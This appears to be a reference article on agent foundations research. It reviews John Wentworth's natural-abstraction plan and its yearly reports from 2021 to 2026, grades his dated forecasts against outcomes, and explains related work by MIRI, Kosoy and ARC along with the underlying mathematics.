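# Timelines and progress reports of agent foundations research: what was forecast, what was delivered, and how far to discount it

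## What agent foundations research is and what its forecasts measure

Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical theory of how agents model the world, hold goals, reason and choose. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings, such as a person, a future AI system or, arguably, a bacterium. The field developed mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The research is meant to help solve AI alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to do what people want. Most researchers in the field want to have the theory before AI becomes powerful enough for a mistake to be irreversible, so they have a deadline, but nobody knows when it is. Some of them have published estimates of how long the work will take and reports on its progress.

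### What the theory would explain

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen and changes it only through a controller, and he can hold all of it in his head. There is already a good theory of agents like Alexei. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a formal model of an agent that considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers feel they understand it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it. She can also alter herself, and the world may contain copies of her. There is no comparable theory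 of agents like Emmy, and any real AI system is in her position.

One of their puzzles gives the flavour. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It has access to its own source code, and it decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the five brings more, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the five. It therefore does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so P is true. The agent can follow this reasoning too, which means it can prove that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that much about a statement can prove the statement itself:

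□(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that".

So P is provable, and giving the agent enough time to search causes it to make the mistake of taking the five.

Demski and Garrabrant sort problems like this into four groups. Decision theory covers the kind of choice just described. Embedded world-models concerns how an agent can represent a world much larger than itself. Robust delegation concerns how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, and subsystem alignment concerns how it can keep its own parts from working towards other goals.

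### Why its proponents want theory before engineering

Agent foundations researchers doubt that alignment can be solved the way engineers usually work, by building a thing, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. John Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, starts from Goodhart's law: when people optimise hard for a proxy, it stops tracking the thing it stood for. He imagines engineers who worry that a secure device leaks information by radio. They design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary recovers the secrets from subtler statistics. If they had required zero *mutual information*, no adversary could have succeeded, because the two signals would then be statistically independent. For example, suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks X². The correlation between X and X² is zero, yet anyone who sees the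 leak knows whether X was 0.

Wentworth calls a definition that survives this kind of pressure a "True Name", and he wants True Names for goals, optimisation and possibly human values. He grants that people sometimes manage without them, since markets produced decent nails long before anyone had a theory of markets. But people also got markets and encryption wrong, repeatedly and sometimes disastrously, and he expects a misaligned AI to look fine at first glance. Much of his argument depends on that last expectation, so someone who thinks weaker systems will fail visibly, and early enough for people to learn from the failures, has less reason to accept the argument.

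In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Vanessa Kosoy (2023) compares alignment proofs to security proofs in cryptography. A proof that a design is aligned within some mathematical model narrows the question of its safety to whether the model's assumptions hold. The proof alone does not make the design safe, just as a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. Kosoy also argues that experiments without theory give little confidence about new scales and architectures.

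MIRI calls its aim deconfusion, meaning work intended to replace vague concepts with ones precise enough to reason and build with. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, illustrates it with infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not say coherently what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Georg Cantor and others later worked out an answer that is easy to pass on, so a student today can give one.

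Theorists themselves disagree about how much they need experiments. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, finds it hard to think how experiments would be relevant to his work, because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet. A commenter on his essay objects that humans and current AI models do exist, and that there is little reason to trust a theory of agency that explains nothing about either. Wentworth's view is closer to the commenter's. He wants theorists to keep trying to build things with their concepts, because failed attempts are informative.

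### Four programmes

Wentworth's programme concerns natural abstractions, which are summaries of parts of the world that many different minds would converge on because of how the world is structured ("tree" is a plausible candidate). When he published *The Plan* in 2021, he had spent a couple of years on the topic. He hoped for a "thermometer of abstraction", an instrument that could reliably measure such summaries, including inside a trained neural network.

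Kosoy first described the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. Her goal is a general theory of agents with provable guarantees. She starts from AIXI and tries to fix its defects with learning theory and complexity theory, which study what a system can learn and compute with limited resources.

MIRI's research programme is the oldest of the four. The institute published its first technical agenda in 2014. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote it, according to the announcement *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski later recast the agenda's problems as embedded agency.

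Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its theorists want to analyse a neural network's weights to estimate how often it would behave catastrophically, without waiting for a catastrophe to appear in a sample of its behaviour, as one of them explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC does not present this as agent foundations, and its mathematics is more about computations in general than about agents. It is still a useful comparison because its theory programme has the same ultimate purpose and its researchers report publicly on what they have and have not achieved.

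### What would count as a payoff

Supporters of this research have not always been clear about what would count as success. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) identifies four arguments for MIRI's agenda, each requiring more of the research than the last. The first is that the research has incidental uses, such as showing how a flawed decision procedure might go wrong. The second, deconfusion, is that researchers who think more clearly about agents will be better at spotting and fixing safety problems, even without a finished theory. The third, precise specification, is that the research could produce a theory exact enough for someone to build an aligned agent from the ground up. The fourth, prediction, is that it could produce a theory that lets people foresee roughly what any given agent will do, even an opaque neural network.

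Rice and Manheim use quantifiers to describe the difference between building and predicting. A builder needs only that we can understand and predict how at least one AI system will act, while a predictor needs this to be true of every system, whoever built it and however they did it.

The programmes have different goals. Kosoy wants the finished theory, though she adds that just knowing it would sharpen people's intuitions, much as the concepts of "heat" and "entropy" help an engineer who is not calculating anything. Wentworth wants a predictive theory and expects tools for neural networks along the way. Soares wrote that solutions were only ever meant to give later developers a clear view of the problem, not to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned system. The same result can therefore meet one person's goal and not another's. Soares lists logical induction, a method MIRI's researchers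 published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, among MIRI's successes at deconfusion. He also quotes a MIRI board member as saying that it contains "no practical engineering at all".

Several critics think the more ambitious payoffs will never come. Rice and Manheim cite Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who expects MIRI's theories to stay too imprecise to support several layers of reasoning built on them. They also read Christiano as a sceptic, because he thinks good reasoning is probably messy. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, worried that AIXI, which is very close to this kind of research, does not seem to have been any use for real AI systems.

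Dewey's objection concerns the theory-practice gap, the work between having a theory and making it function on real systems such as neural networks. In *The Plan*, Wentworth expects most of the work of understanding to go into crossing this gap. He also expects crossing it to be very hard only the first few times, just as engineers found many more solid-state devices easy to make once the first field-effect transistor worked. AIXI suggests that a theory can also go a long time without being made to work in practice. Either way, the date of a theorem is little help in predicting when a usable tool will follow.

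### Four kinds of statement

Researchers make four kinds of statement about how they stand against the deadline:

- An *arrival forecast* is an estimate of when transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) or AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will exist.
- A *payoff forecast* is an estimate of when a research programme will yield results usable for aligning AI.
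- The *chance of success in time* is the probability that the payoff comes before the arrival.
- A *progress rating* is a verdict on the work so far. It carries no date.

If A is the arrival date and R is the payoff date (infinite if the payoff never comes), the chance of success in time is P(R < A). This probability can fall because AI companies are moving faster than expected, even if the research goes exactly to plan. A researcher who reports only this probability has not said when the payoff will come.

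*The Plan* shows how easily readers can mix these up. Wentworth wrote it as a dialogue with an imagined sceptic, who asks whether he has "really long timelines". He answers that his median is "maybe 10-15 years". In this community "timelines" means the time until AGI arrives, so this is an arrival forecast, which he says is a gut estimate. Later the sceptic says, "But, like, 10-15 years?!?", and Wentworth replies by discussing how fast the *research* will go. A reader who starts there could reasonably think the project needs 10-15 years.

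The misreading changes when the forecast can be graded. As a payoff forecast, ten to fifteen years from 2021 would fall due between 2031 and 2036, and nobody could yet call it late. But Wentworth forecast that the field would have a workable paradigm, meaning a shared sense of which questions to ask and which tools to use, in about five years, or around the end of 2026. His "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time" is a separate claim about the order in which the two things happen.

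In her 2023 report, Kosoy rates progress per hour of work as "pretty good" and is fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution, but she finds it much harder to say whether the solution will come in time. Her rating is not evidence that a solution is near, and she writes that most of the work still lies ahead.

### What makes a forecast gradable

An outsider can grade a forecast only if it has a date, a stated probability, and an outcome that people who disagree could both observe. A forecast without a date can always still come true, and the probability is needed to judge how much a miss should count against the forecaster. One standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). If the predicted event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.81 for a forecaster who gave it 90% and 0.36 for one who gave it 60%.

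Few statements in this field meet all three conditions. In 2021 Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, which gives a date and a fairly observable outcome but no probability. His five-year estimate for a paradigm has a rough date, but he calls whether anyone else adopts it "a more open question", which more or less leaves him to judge whether the forecast came true. The estimate of a better-than-even chance of success gives a rough probability, but nobody can settle it before AGI exists.

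Most of the record therefore consists of researchers assessing their own work. This seems to have more to do with what they are trying to produce than with vanity. Soares conceded in 2018 that, for the moment, outsiders would have to judge MIRI's deconfusion research mostly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations. Rice and Manheim add that no academic discipline has adopted the research or fully evaluated it. Some of the research is also private.

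MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* shows what self-grading can and cannot do. Each year MIRI predicted its progress in several areas on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and later graded itself on the same scale, counting some results it had not yet written up. For 2016, it had predicted 1 for Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself) and gave itself 4. It had predicted 3 for both error tolerance and value specification, and gave them 1 and 2 respectively. MIRI then merged most of this work into one category, with a prediction of 3 and a score of 4 for 2016, so misses of three, two and one points became a single miss of one point. To its credit, MIRI pointed this out, but no outsider could have checked whether Vingean reflection deserved the 4.

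### Inside and outside views

Because these forecasts are so hard to grade, a reader has to decide how much to trust the method behind them. An *inside view* is a forecast based on the details of the project, while an *outside view* is based on how similar projects have turned out. Wentworth's five-year estimate came from "eyeballing the current rate of progress, plus a gut feel", which is an inside view. He was more willing to take an outside view on the arrival of AGI. Judging from the details alone, he would not have been shocked by another AI winter (a slump in progress and funding), but he noted that the models behind that prediction had done badly in recent years.

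For his own research, the obvious outside view was MIRI's slow progress on the same subject. He raised this himself but set it aside, arguing that MIRI had been asking not quite the right questions in not quite the right ways. He may well be right, but almost anyone starting a new attempt at an old problem would say the same, so his argument should probably persuade an outsider less than it persuaded him.

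The harder problem with an outside view is choosing what to compare the field to. Altair likens agent foundations to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out without experiments. His critic replies that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises neatly, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. Another commenter responds with a list of successes, including Einstein's thought experiments, and argues that a few large ones can justify an approach that usually fails. That is a reasonable argument for funding the research, but not for expecting results by any particular year.

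## Forecasts and yearly reports on natural abstractions, 2021 to 2026

Wentworth's timelines are probably easier to check than those of the other researchers. He has published a report on his plan every December since 2021, so readers can compare each one with earlier reports, and he says plainly when something has failed. Much of his record is still hard to grade because he changed parts of the plan and revealed his most precise estimate only a year after making it.

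### The 2021 plan and its fallback

*The Plan* had two main steps. Researchers would sort out their basic confusions about agency, then build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them, which Wentworth called ambitious value learning. This version is the source of his better-than-even odds of success in time, his median AGI timeline of 10 to 15 years and his five-year forecast of a paradigm.

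He also set out an order of work, with abstraction first and then selection theorems, which are results about the structures that training or evolution tends to produce. For instance, he wanted to know why trained neural networks and living organisms are so modular. He thought either topic could bring about the new paradigm. With a working "thermometer of abstraction", researchers could measure whether a trained network has a notion of a tree, or of human values, instead of arguing about it. He warned that other people probably wouldn't find this plausible yet.

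Even if AGI were coming early, Wentworth did not plan to change strategy much until it was 18 to 24 months away. He allowed that long to put something together from the best understanding available at the time. He expected the work to take less than 12 months and added the rest as a margin for safety, some iteration and the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. If he had learned in 2021 that AGI was two years off, he would have spent a few more months on his algorithms for extracting abstractions and then mostly applied them to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

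He thought waiting so long was justified because even partial progress on the theory would be worth more than the same effort spent elsewhere. That may be right, but the fallback only helps someone who knows that AGI is coming about two years before it arrives. It therefore depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and he called his own forecast a gut estimate. He also gave no separate odds that the hurried version would work.

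### 2022: a missed demonstration and a private schedule

In December 2022 Wentworth reported that the plan was going "pretty well", but he wrote that the one item with a firm due date "basically didn't happen". He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of that year. Attempts on the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, mostly failed, although a narrower calculation in a small image-generating network worked quite well.

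He attributed the delay partly to other work. He had said yes to almost every conference and workshop in the first half of 2022, which he later considered a mistake, and had also spent a lot of time training new researchers. Such delays are common, but an inside view tends to leave them out because they can't be predicted from the mathematics of abstraction.

He thought the theory had moved considerably faster than expected and the work of applying it slightly slower. He noted that this combination can be a sign of a theory losing touch with reality, but considered the differences too small to worry about yet.

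According to the same report, he had privately estimated in 2021 that the whole plan would take about eight years, extrapolating from his gut feeling about the rate of progress. He expected to spend roughly three years on the core concepts of agent foundations and five on crossing the theory-practice gap. The two kinds of work would overlap, with the theory coming somewhat earlier. By December 2022 he thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead, with seven years to go.

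This is the clearest payoff forecast in any of his reports. It implies that the core theory should have been ready around the end of 2024 and the whole plan around the end of 2029. It also helps to explain his public odds. A project that took exactly eight years would finish two years before the early end of his AGI median and seven years before the late end:

(10 − 8) / 8 = 25% and (15 − 8) / 8 ≈ 88%

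So the work could overrun by between a quarter and seven-eighths and still be finished by the date when he thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. He described the better-than-even figure as his outside view, which already allowed for the planning fallacy and unpleasant surprises, but by this calculation the allowance was fairly modest.

His claim to be on schedule is hard to assess. The only result he had set a date for that year had not appeared, and nobody else had seen the schedule until he graded himself against it. He may have been right that theory was the more important part and was going well, but outsiders had no way to check.

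The 2022 report also blurred the difference between when AGI would arrive and when the research would succeed. Wentworth wrote that the formation of a paradigm was why he had been so optimistic about solving alignment in the next 10 to 15 years, "now 9-14". In 2021, 10 to 15 years had been his median for AGI, so he presumably meant that the research had that long before AGI arrived. His actual estimate for the research was eight years, but other people repeated the longer figure as a schedule for the work. The blurb for The Bayesian Conspiracy's *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023), a podcast episode published the following month, says he thinks "we can align AI. In 10-15 years", with odds better than even.

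He gave a more detailed forecast for AGI in the discussion under the report. He thought deep learning needed about one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies modern language models, to reach human-level AI. He put 20 to 30% on AGI arriving in about five years, around the end of 2027. He expected to move his estimate later if a couple of years passed without such a breakthrough, and he said his median fell in that scenario.

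### The hope that the field would converge

A good part of Wentworth's optimism in 2022 came from what other researchers were working on. He thought that he, Christiano and Garrabrant had all come to work on roughly the same problem by early 2022, and that interpretability researchers were approaching it from the experimental side. He saw people converging on a problem from different directions as a typical early sign of a paradigm. When a reader asked which part of Garrabrant's work he meant, he replied that Garrabrant hadn't published much on the topic and that they had discussed it in person. At least some of the evidence for convergence was therefore not public.

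He gave a 40% chance that the field of alignment would converge within one to two years on "decoding the internal language of neural nets" as its main work. He expected a paradigm to follow naturally, with experimenters interpreting networks and theorists working out what kinds of structure the experimenters should look for.

That did not happen by the end of 2024. Interpretability had grown a lot, but Wentworth called its focus on language models a mistake. He wanted researchers to study networks that generate images, because pixels are closer than text to the physical world. He never formally graded the 40% forecast, but his 2024 report leaves little doubt about the outcome. This doesn't count heavily against him, since by giving 40% he was saying the event probably wouldn't happen. His Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. But his overall optimism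 relied on an outcome he considered less likely than not.

Wentworth also changed the plan's aim in 2022. He had ignored corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, because he doubted the idea was coherent. He now thought it might be, and wanted to find out empirically which of several possible goals an AI could naturally represent. His daily research changed little, because he thought any of these goals would require a theory of abstraction.

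He explained the principle more fully in the 2023 version of *The Plan*. He imagines many ways that things could go well and works on problems that block most of them, rather than pursuing one particular plan, so that the work will probably still be useful when events take an unexpected turn. His example is someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, who would benefit from getting good at measuring things and building prototypes quickly, whatever design eventually won. This is a sensible way to choose research under uncertainty, but it also lets him replace a step in the plan without anyone being able to say that the forecast was wrong.

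### 2023: a larger theory without a date

The 2023 version gave no new odds for the plan and no completion date. It repeated the 18-24 month fallback almost word for word. Wentworth now hoped to understand abstraction well enough to interpret networks reliably, find a good alignment target among an AI's own concepts, and point the AI's planning process at that target, a step he called "retargeting the search".

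Wentworth hoped that the theory would eventually lead to a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures inside any system shaped by training or evolution tend to match natural abstractions in its surroundings. Researchers could use the theorem to work out which parts of a network to treat as meaningful units and what those units represent. He described this as a medium-term goal but did not give a number of years. Several problems would remain even then, including corrigibility and a theory of agents that copy themselves.

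He and his collaborator David Lorell had developed natural latents, variables that account for the dependence between parts of a system and that an observer can recover from different parts of it. The new framework tolerated approximation and, unlike his earlier mathematics, did not require infinite systems. The pair had also spent a couple of months trying to apply the theory to an image-generating network, and they planned to turn any success into a simple product to get honest feedback from users. This progress looked reasonably healthy against the eight-year schedule.

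The only probability in the 2023 report was for a different route to alignment. Wentworth repeated an earlier estimate of roughly 10% that alignment would work "by default", meaning that developers would reward networks for behaviour people approve of, fix problems as they noticed them, and end up with an aligned system. He expected the networks to learn human-like concepts but doubted that the rewards would align them, because human judges make systematic errors and a network that learned perfectly from their judgements would learn those errors too.

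### 2024: lower odds

Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build a product, an image editor that would let people change natural features of a picture. They took the easiest and crudest option at each step to see whether the theory would work without much further effort. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little about why. In December 2024 Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". They spent several more weeks on fluid mechanics without notable results.

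A reader reminded him of his 2022 remark about theory losing touch with practice. He answered that connecting the two had been about as hard as he expected. He was more worried about the opposite danger, that researchers would learn things about current networks that turned out to be irrelevant to future ones. He also thought the image editor had achieved about as much as his earlier experiment on a much smaller network, but that he and Lorell had aimed for more, such as moving one person's head without changing the rest of the picture.

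The failure is also relevant to Wentworth's fallback, which was to build something quickly from the best theory available if AGI were 18 to 24 months away, although he did not make the connection. The image editor was a much smaller and easier version of that task, with nothing at stake, and they learned little even from the failure. This one trial on record isn't encouraging, though a longer and more careful effort might well go better.

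He explained his lower odds of a good outcome differently, saying he had "largely given up" on the hope that the whole field would soon find a paradigm and speed up. He had no firm number but said the probability was now definitely below 50%.

This is slightly different from the quantity he gave in 2021. Then he was estimating the chance that the plan would work in time, and in 2024 he was estimating the chance of a good outcome by any route. If the plan's success would bring about a good outcome, then

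P(plan works in time) ≤ P(good outcome) < 50%.

The plan's own odds may have fallen further than the comparison suggests, because some of the remaining probability comes from other routes, such as alignment by default.

Wentworth said the change was less dire than it sounded. He and Lorell already had results far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from a team of two. He now assumed they would have to do more of the work themselves, with help from a narrower set of people on narrower projects.

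### What a shortfall of three to four times means

According to the 2024 report, Wentworth and Lorell had estimated earlier that year that they would need to become roughly 3-4 times as productive to feel that they were basically on track. Wentworth thought this was difficult but plausible. He said that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, and he hoped that useful feedback from experiments would provide much of the next increase.

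If they needed to work three to four times as fast to finish in the time available, then at their existing pace the job would take three to four times as long as they had. He didn't give the deadline, so the length in years is uncertain. If they had about ten years, the job would take 30 to 40 at that pace. If they were still using the eight-year schedule, which had about five years left, it would take 15 to 20. Both estimates differ greatly from the report two years earlier that everything was on schedule.

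The estimate also becomes more demanding with every year that passes without the improvement. Suppose the deadline is T years away, the job would take kT years at the old pace, and the improvement arrives only after d years. The pace needed for the remaining time is then

m = (kT − d) / (T − d).

With ten years in total, a two-year delay raises the required pace from 3-4 times the old pace to 3.5-4.75 times. With five years in total, the same delay raises it to between about 4.3 and 6 times.

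Wentworth also didn't say whether being on track meant having the theory finished by the time AGI arrives, having a working method for aligning AI, or just having even odds of success. He and Lorell didn't explain how they measured productivity either. It isn't obvious how to do this in theoretical work, where a single good definition can contribute more than a year of calculations, as the definition of natural latents arguably did. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of how far behind they felt, which was a long way.

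### 2025 and 2026: looking for the next foothold

The 2025 update to *The Plan* contains no odds, dates or revised productivity estimate. Wentworth and Lorell still published some work on natural latents but had turned mainly to looking for "the next foothold", meaning another piece of rigorous theory to build on. They described this search as wide open and very exploratory, and did not yet know what the foothold would look like.

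They were working on the problem from two directions. In the first, they start with the physical world and ask which of its properties make some summaries better than others. Their standard example is a gas. Collisions between molecules quickly erase almost all information about how the gas started out, so any observer who isn't omniscient ends up predicting its behavior from its energy, volume and number of particles. In the second, they start with trained networks and look for general laws about how patterns in the data end up inside them.

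The pair had made more progress on the physical side, but large problems remained open there. Their theory specifies what information has to pass between distant parts of a system, but gives much less detail about how to represent it. It might identify the variables in a high-level law, such as the laws of gases or electrical circuits, without providing the law itself. They understood the side that starts with networks even less.

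This matters for the private schedule Wentworth revealed in 2022, which allowed three years for the core theory, until the end of 2024. A year after that date, he wrote that one could reasonably call natural latents the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far. He had expected theory and practice to overlap, so the end of 2024 was not a strict deadline, but his update does not describe a nearly complete theory. The sequence of work planned in 2021 has also slipped. After four years, Wentworth was still working mainly on abstraction, and the general laws of trained systems that were supposed to come next remained mostly unknown.

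One reader made this complaint in the comments on the 2025 update to *The Plan*. He thought Wentworth was making little progress relative to how close Wentworth said he was, and cited the 3-4 times estimate, which he took to assume about ten years until AGI. In his view, Wentworth and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, when they should have studied many particular concepts closely and generalised step by step. He thought natural latents lumped together things that linguists routinely distinguish, such as a particular tree and the category of trees. He admitted that he hadn't followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024, and asked for evidence that it would be useful.

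A second reader agreed and also claimed that at least 10,000 existing contributions to the understanding of concepts were as good or better. The first reader strongly disagreed with that claim. He was unsure that the mathematics was very useful but rated Wentworth's philosophical work on alignment highly. The second reader later said that the number might be nearer 1,000 and that he was counting people throughout history. They were debating how much Wentworth had contributed, and nobody defended the pace of the work against the complaint.

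The core theory is late by Wentworth's own numbers, so the complaint about pace seems fair. It is harder to say whether the method is wrong, since physics has sometimes advanced by jumping from a few examples to a general law.

The second reader also doubted the final step of the plan. He argued that human values are spread messily through the whole mind, so nobody could make a small edit that left someone devoted for life to an arbitrary goal. Another commenter replied that people can easily work out what they would do if they had different goals, which suggests that the machinery for planning is separable from the goals it serves. After a few hours' thought, the second reader became somewhat more optimistic about redirecting a mind towards a well-defined research problem, but not towards human values. If he is right, much of the plan's intended benefit would remain out of reach even with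 a complete theory of abstraction.

Wentworth publishes his reports at the end of the year, so the 2026 report is not out yet. During the year he said he was about 80% confident that two problems on natural latents, for which he and Lorell had offered prizes, had been solved, both with a lot of help from language models. He had spent several months mostly on interpretability experiments, and said that AI tools had begun to speed up meaningful parts of the work, but he didn't say by how much. In the 2023 version of *The Plan* he had written that he spent most of his time theorising and that coding a test case took only days, so faster coding alone is unlikely to make up a shortfall of three to four times.

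### The dated claims and their outcomes

The table shows how the forecasts stood in October 2026. Where Wentworth has not given a verdict, the outcome is inferred from his later reports or from events.

| Made | Claim | Due | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | Efficient abstraction algorithms ready to demonstrate | Mid-2022 | Missed | Wentworth, 2022 |
| Dec 2021 | A workable paradigm in about 5 years, ideally shared by the field | Dec 2026 | No shared paradigm; his own is incomplete | Wentworth on the field; otherwise inference |
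| Dec 2021 | Median for AGI 10-15 years away | 2031-2036 | Open | Nobody yet |
| Dec 2021 | Better than even odds of success in time | Arrival of AGI | Open; odds of a good outcome below 50% since 2024 | Wentworth revised it |
| 2021, disclosed Dec 2022 | Core theory in about 3 years | End of 2024 | Incomplete a year later | Inference |
| 2021, disclosed Dec 2022 | Whole plan in about 8 years | End of 2029 | Open | Wentworth said on schedule in 2022 |
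| Dec 2022 | 40%: the field converges on decoding networks' internal language | Dec 2023 to Dec 2024 | Did not happen | Inference from his 2024 report |
| Dec 2022 | 20-30%: AGI in about 5 years | About the end of 2027 | Open | Nobody yet |
| Dec 2024 | If excitement about reasoning models is overblown, an AI winter is likely | About the end of 2025 | No winter | Events |
| Dec 2024 | If it is not overblown, self-improving AI in 2-3 years | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | Open | Nobody yet |

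Most of the forecasts that have come due have gone badly, but there are only a handful and they aren't independent. A delay in the theory would hold up the algorithms, and the lack of a working tool would make it harder to persuade the rest of the field. The forecasts that matter most for alignment are still unresolved.

### Is there a paradigm?

In his five-year forecast, Wentworth expected the whole field to acquire a roadmap and a set of tools, or at the very least to have a workable paradigm himself. The forecast for the field will fail unless something dramatic happens by December. Wentworth gave up most of his hope for it in 2024, and he is unlikely to be biased against his own forecast.

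He arguably met the weaker one. He and Lorell have a central definition, a set of standard test cases, a division of the problem into two parts and a list of what is missing from each. At least one outsider has also worked within the framework, finding a counterexample that appears to settle one of the two prize problems (Lorell himself answered the other with a proof). In 2021 he said that being fundamentally confused meant not knowing which questions to ask, which approximations work, what to ignore and how to break the problem into parts. He can now answer some of those questions better.

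However, in 2021 he also said he expected the change to let researchers investigate the key questions empirically, in ways that generalise, and get proper feedback on their ideas. In 2024 he wrote that his source of empirical feedback was not really up and running. In 2025 he was still looking for the next piece of theory without knowing what it would look like, although a roadmap should give a better idea of what comes next.

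The framework is also hard for other people to learn. A former manager of MIRI's communications team, who has a background in computer science, began working with Wentworth full time in January 2026. She found that a few hours of his explanations gave her about a week's worth of material to study, and that he had never properly written down or explained much of what he knew. She planned to write it up herself, which would help. Her account suggests that much of the paradigm, if there is one, has so far been known only to Wentworth.

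On balance, the weaker forecast also looks like a miss, though a much closer one. Wentworth has a research programme with a promising first result, but not yet the measuring instrument that was supposed to make it a science. A breakthrough in the last months of 2026 could change the grade.

### An AI winter or self-improving AI

In December 2024 Wentworth's AGI forecast depended on whether systems like OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, would reach criticality. He used that word for the ability of systems to improve themselves autonomously across a broad range of abilities. His median guess was that they would not reach it. In that case, he thought AGI was probably another transformer-sized breakthrough away, ten years or so seemed reasonable, and an AI winter was likely "in the next year or so". If that guess was wrong, he expected criticality in two to three years.

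The winter Wentworth predicted did not come. By 2026 he was reporting that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could write all the code he needed for his day-to-day experiments. He had predicted a winter only if the excitement was overblown, so its absence is evidence that the excitement wasn't overblown, rather than a simple refutation of his forecast. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely overblown excitement was to lead to a winter.

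Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose someone in 2024 gave 60% to the excitement being overblown, and thought a winter had a 70% chance in that case and a 5% chance otherwise. After seeing no winter, they should lower the 60% to

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 32%.

If they had given a winter only a 30% chance in the overblown case, the answer would be about 53%, hardly a change. The weaker connection is defensible, since AI tools can be useful enough to sustain funding without being able to improve themselves. A reader of the 2025 update to *The Plan* suggested a similar middle course, in which progress continues but criticality is still about five years away.

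The forecast of criticality in two to three years can't be graded until the end of 2027. Wentworth's experience in 2026 is mixed evidence for it. AI had begun to speed up his research, but he still found its interpretations of results and its suggestions for what to try next mostly useless.

If criticality were coming by the end of 2027, then under the 18-24 month rule, he would have needed to switch to the fallback strategy by the middle of 2026 at the latest. His recent interpretability experiments resemble what he said in 2021 he would do with two years left, but they also fit the ordinary programme he described in 2025, and he did not say that he thought the two-year period had begun. In the 2025 update, he planned to keep working mainly on foundations until very late, even if AGI was coming soon.

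## What the natural abstractions work has produced

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), written before he published any forecasts, Wentworth proposed an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and write them out in a standard format. Nobody has built one. The project has produced a few theorems about when two minds' concepts must match, and several attempts to apply the ideas, most of which failed.

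### The hypothesis and the planned test

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.

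An electronic circuit fits all three fairly well. A resistor contains a huge number of molecules, but the rest of the circuit responds only to the relation between its voltage and its current, V = IR. Engineers think of resistors this way, and it is hard to imagine an intelligent circuit designer who didn't.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes first developing practical algorithms for computing such summaries in simulated environments, because the brute-force calculation involves far too many variables. Wentworth would then train networks on those environments and check whether they had learned the same summaries. He would also look for theorems predicting which systems learn which abstractions, though he was not yet sure what form these should take. Finally, he would apply the finished measuring tool to the real world and see whether people recognised the abstractions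 it identified.

One reader complained that the plan didn't make clear what would count as failure. Another objected that the search was circular. A short summary of a system can't predict every molecule elsewhere, so at best it predicts other summaries, and a researcher would need to know which of those matter before finding any. Wentworth's later mathematics mostly avoids this problem by defining an abstraction as something that different parts of the world share, so researchers don't have to choose what to predict, though they still have to decide what the parts are.

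### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth published his first main result, *The Telephone Theorem*, in August 2021. It models the physical world as a game of Telephone, in which people whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version the nth person hears. Each person hears only the one before, so the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ), which measures how much the nth version reveals about the original, never rises as n grows. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and near that limit each step loses almost nothing. In the long run, any information about the original that remains is passed on almost perfectly.

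For example, suppose the message is a single 0 or 1 and each listener mishears it 1% of the time. The first listener has about 0.92 bits of information about the original. The hundredth listener is right only 57% of the time and has about 0.013 bits.

The theorem also describes the form that surviving information takes. Information about M₀ passes from one version to the next without any loss only if there are functions f and g such that

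f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

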